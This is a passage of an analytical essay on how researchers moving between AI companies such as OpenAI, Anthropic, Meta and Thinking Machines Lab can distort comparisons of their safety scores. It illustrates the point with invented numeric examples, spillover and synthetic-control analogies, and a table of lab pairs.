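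The example also shows how a ranking could hide the success of the race to the top that Anthropic hopes for. If the rival would have scored 50 alone and Anthropic's influence raised it to 80, the gap between them would disappear. A reader of the ranking might conclude that Anthropic had made no difference, even though its strategy had worked.

Hires who also speed up the rival's technical progress complicate this further. Suppose danger is capability multiplied by the share of safety points a company lacks. A rival with a capability of 100 and a safety score of 30 out of 100 has a danger of 70. If hires raise its capability to 150 and its safety score to 50, the danger rises to 75, even though the company has become more careful.

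On safety measures, h is probably small for Meta and xAI, and perhaps larger for Thinking Machines Lab. The case for an effect on capability is stronger, particularly at Meta. So the gap in safety scores may be roughly right for Meta but leave out a harm, if OpenAI's former staff helped Meta build stronger models sooner.

### What a lab adds to the people who leave it

Talented people would have strengthened some AI company no matter where they had worked before. Sutskever, for example, was already a researcher at Google when he helped found OpenAI. A lab therefore deserves credit or blame only for what it added to its staff's skill, contacts and ability to raise money.

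Suppose the hires in the example gave the rival 20 points, but would have given it 12 if they had spent those years at Google instead. The lab then accounts for only 8 of the 20 points, and its own difference is 38 rather than 50. The rival could also have hired other people for the jobs, which would reduce the figure further.

Anthropic may have contributed fairly little to Mirendil. Neyshabur spent more than five years at Alphabet, co-leading reasoning research for Gemini, before spending about a year at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic's most specific contribution was probably Mehta's work on its internal research platform. Anthropic's reputation may have helped the founders raise their first $200 million without a product, but investors might have backed their record at Google too.

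OpenAI contributed much more to Thinking Machines Lab. Murati already knew many of the people she recruited, and by June 2025 she had a team of 60, according to Fortune (2025). She would have struggled to build that team or raise $2 billion without her years at OpenAI.

Some people have worked at both labs, which makes it hard to divide the credit. Schulman spent almost nine years at OpenAI and about six months at Anthropic before joining Murati. When he moved to Anthropic, he wrote in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted that he hoped to "gain new perspectives". His time there could have changed his approach to alignment more than six months would suggest. If his views improved the testing of Inkling, nobody outside Murati's company can say how much credit each lab deserves.

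The replacement objection therefore justifies a smaller correction for staff movement, but not dropping the correction altogether. The objection is most persuasive for people who spent a short time at a lab after a long career elsewhere, and much less persuasive for founders who met their colleagues, made their names and found their investors through the lab.

### Shared ancestry

Two labs may also resemble each other because both employed people who had worked at Google Brain. Fletcher and Vu Khan note that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, who helped start Thinking Machines Lab, had all worked at Google Brain before OpenAI. A habit the company shares with OpenAI may therefore have come from Google Brain.

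A shared background does not distort a comparison between labs the way influence does. If the rival's staff learned good practices at Google that added 20 points to its score, the rival would have had those points even if the lab had never existed, so the 30-point gap needs no correction. Anyone who mistook the shared background for the lab's influence would give the lab too much credit.

One way to separate the two is to ask whether Google had the practice before the people left. For example, Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude probably came from OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which Dario Amodei helped to oversee, rather than from Google. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe a "publish-don't-deploy" culture at Google, where both Amodei and Olah had worked, but Amodei left in 2016, long before Google had a modern chatbot to withhold.

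Fletcher and Vu Khan also write that the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model runs through OpenAI. That seems too strong a claim to make about people, since DeepSeek built a leading model without any known group of recruits from OpenAI. If it were true of people as well as ideas, OpenAI would have almost no independent rivals.

### Whether a few people can matter

Only two people are known to have gone from Anthropic to Meta in the summer of 2025, but even two moves could affect a comparison between the companies. Labs place "extraordinary value on a tiny number of humans", according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), and one or two important hires can attract others. A single person can also hold a job with unusual authority, as Scandinaro does at OpenAI.

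The two recruits at Meta don't seem to be such a case, since neither is known to have been in charge of safety. Even if they accounted for 2 of Meta's points in the invented example, Anthropic's own difference would rise only from 30 to 32. Reviewers who grade companies on incomplete evidence could easily disagree by more than 2 points, so the objection is right about Anthropic and Meta.

It does not work for OpenAI, which lost at least 12 people to Meta that summer and about 20 to Thinking Machines Lab. A group of 20 can set most of the rules in a start-up of 30 people.

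### Judging OpenAI and judging Anthropic

Staff movement matters more for judging some labs than others. The table applies the argument to some of the main pairs.

| Lab judged | Rival | Known staff link | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff founded it | Severe: the rival would probably not exist without the lab |
| OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence | Former OpenAI staff founded or co-founded them | Severe, for the same reason |
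| OpenAI | Meta | 12 recruits in 2025 | Probably small on safety, larger on capability |
| OpenAI | Mistral | None among the founders | Small |
| Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic hired many people, OpenAI few | May overstate the good Anthropic did |
| Anthropic | Meta | Two recruits in 2025 | Very small |
| Anthropic | xAI | No known recruits from Anthropic | Very small |

Anthropic scored a C+ in the 2026 safety index and OpenAI a C, which makes OpenAI look slightly worse than a reasonable alternative. But without OpenAI, Anthropic's founders would not have worked together there, trained GPT-3 or objected to its management. They might have stayed at Google, in universities or at other companies. The worked example assumes that the rival would have had a score even if the lab had never existed, but Anthropic probably would not have had one.

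A full judgement of OpenAI would have to include Anthropic's safety research and the competition it added, as well as what Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab did. This does not excuse OpenAI's own conduct, since a company can break its promises even if its former staff do useful work elsewhere. Reviewers can assess that conduct without deciding what would have happened otherwise.

Departures from Anthropic complicate comparisons between labs much less than departures from OpenAI do, because so few Anthropic employees have gone to competitors. Meta and xAI would very probably be much the same if nobody had ever left Anthropic.

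Anthropic's hiring is a larger concern, because it may have made competitors less careful. According to Mealli and Viviens, the measured difference is the most the treated group can have gained if the spillover hurt the comparison group, and the least if the spillover helped it. So if Anthropic weakened OpenAI by hiring safety researchers such as Leike, the gap between the two companies overstates how much better Anthropic behaves than an ordinary developer would have in its place.

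How Anthropic's hiring affects comparisons between labs depends on whom it hired and whether their old employers replaced them. According to Nolan, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed John Jumper from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. They were known for predicting protein structures, so their move probably took little from DeepMind's safety work. Other recruits came from outside the competing labs. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described moving from a grant-making organisation to help design Claude's character, so that hire did not take a safety researcher from a rival.

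### Comparisons that hold up better

The simplest remedy is to choose rivals that hired few people from the lab. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes a similar approach to experiments on social networks. If users share what they see, researchers can apply a change to a cluster of users with few connections to the rest, so that less of it reaches the comparison group. Among OpenAI's rivals, Mistral and DeepSeek come closest to this kind of separation.

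But the least connected rival may be too different for a useful comparison. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (Cao and Dowd, 2019) re-examined a study of California's 1989 cigarette tax. The original researchers had compared California with a weighted mix of 38 other states, after leaving out 12 that spillovers or other policies might have affected. Cao and Dowd still found signs of spillover among the 38. Nevada had a large weight in the mix, and Californians could buy cigarettes there to avoid the tax. After allowing for spillovers, they estimated a smaller effect in each of the first four years.

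Nevada was a good match for California, but California's smokers were also likely to shop there. Comparisons between AI labs pose the same difficulty. OpenAI closely resembles Anthropic in its products and the strength of its models, but the two also share the most staff history. Mistral is more independent, but it has less money, gives away model weights and works under European law. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, comes out of a tradition of researchers who doubt the value of scaling up transformers, so studying it would reveal little about how a company racing to build the largest models behaves without Anthropic's influence.

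Another remedy is to compare practices from before the hires arrived. Meta's February 2025 safety framework is better evidence than its April 2026 framework of what Meta would do without recruits from OpenAI and Anthropic. This helps with established companies but not with Thinking Machines Lab or Safe Superintelligence, which had no practices before their founders came.

Dates can also give a rough estimate of how much the hires changed a lab's score, if someone is willing to guess how much it would have changed without them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival scores 40 before the hires and 50 a year later. If new laws and other causes could have moved its score by at most 8 points in either direction, the hires added between 2 and 18 points. If those causes could have moved it by up to 12, the range is −2 to 22, so the hires may have had no effect or even lowered the score.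 AI regulation changed so much between 2025 and 2026 that the wider range is more realistic for Meta.

Practices that no departing employee worked on are also useful for comparing labs. The OpenAI recruits Zuckerberg introduced in his memo had built models, and none is known to have written OpenAI's policy for staff who raise concerns. These hires therefore probably had little effect on how Meta's policy differs from OpenAI's. This inference is safer for specialised technical work than for norms, because anyone who has worked under a policy can recommend it to a new employer.

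Even a comparison that meets all these conditions removes only the influence of staff. Axios describes frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem", in which companies invest in one another, buy one another's services and rely on the same cloud providers. They also read one another's publications. Anthropic published its first safety framework more than 16 months before Meta, which published its own to keep the promise it had made in Seoul. Meta made that promise after Anthropic had shown what such a framework could look like. If Anthropic's example helped to produce the promise, Meta might have taken longer without it, in which case the gap understates the difference Anthropic made.
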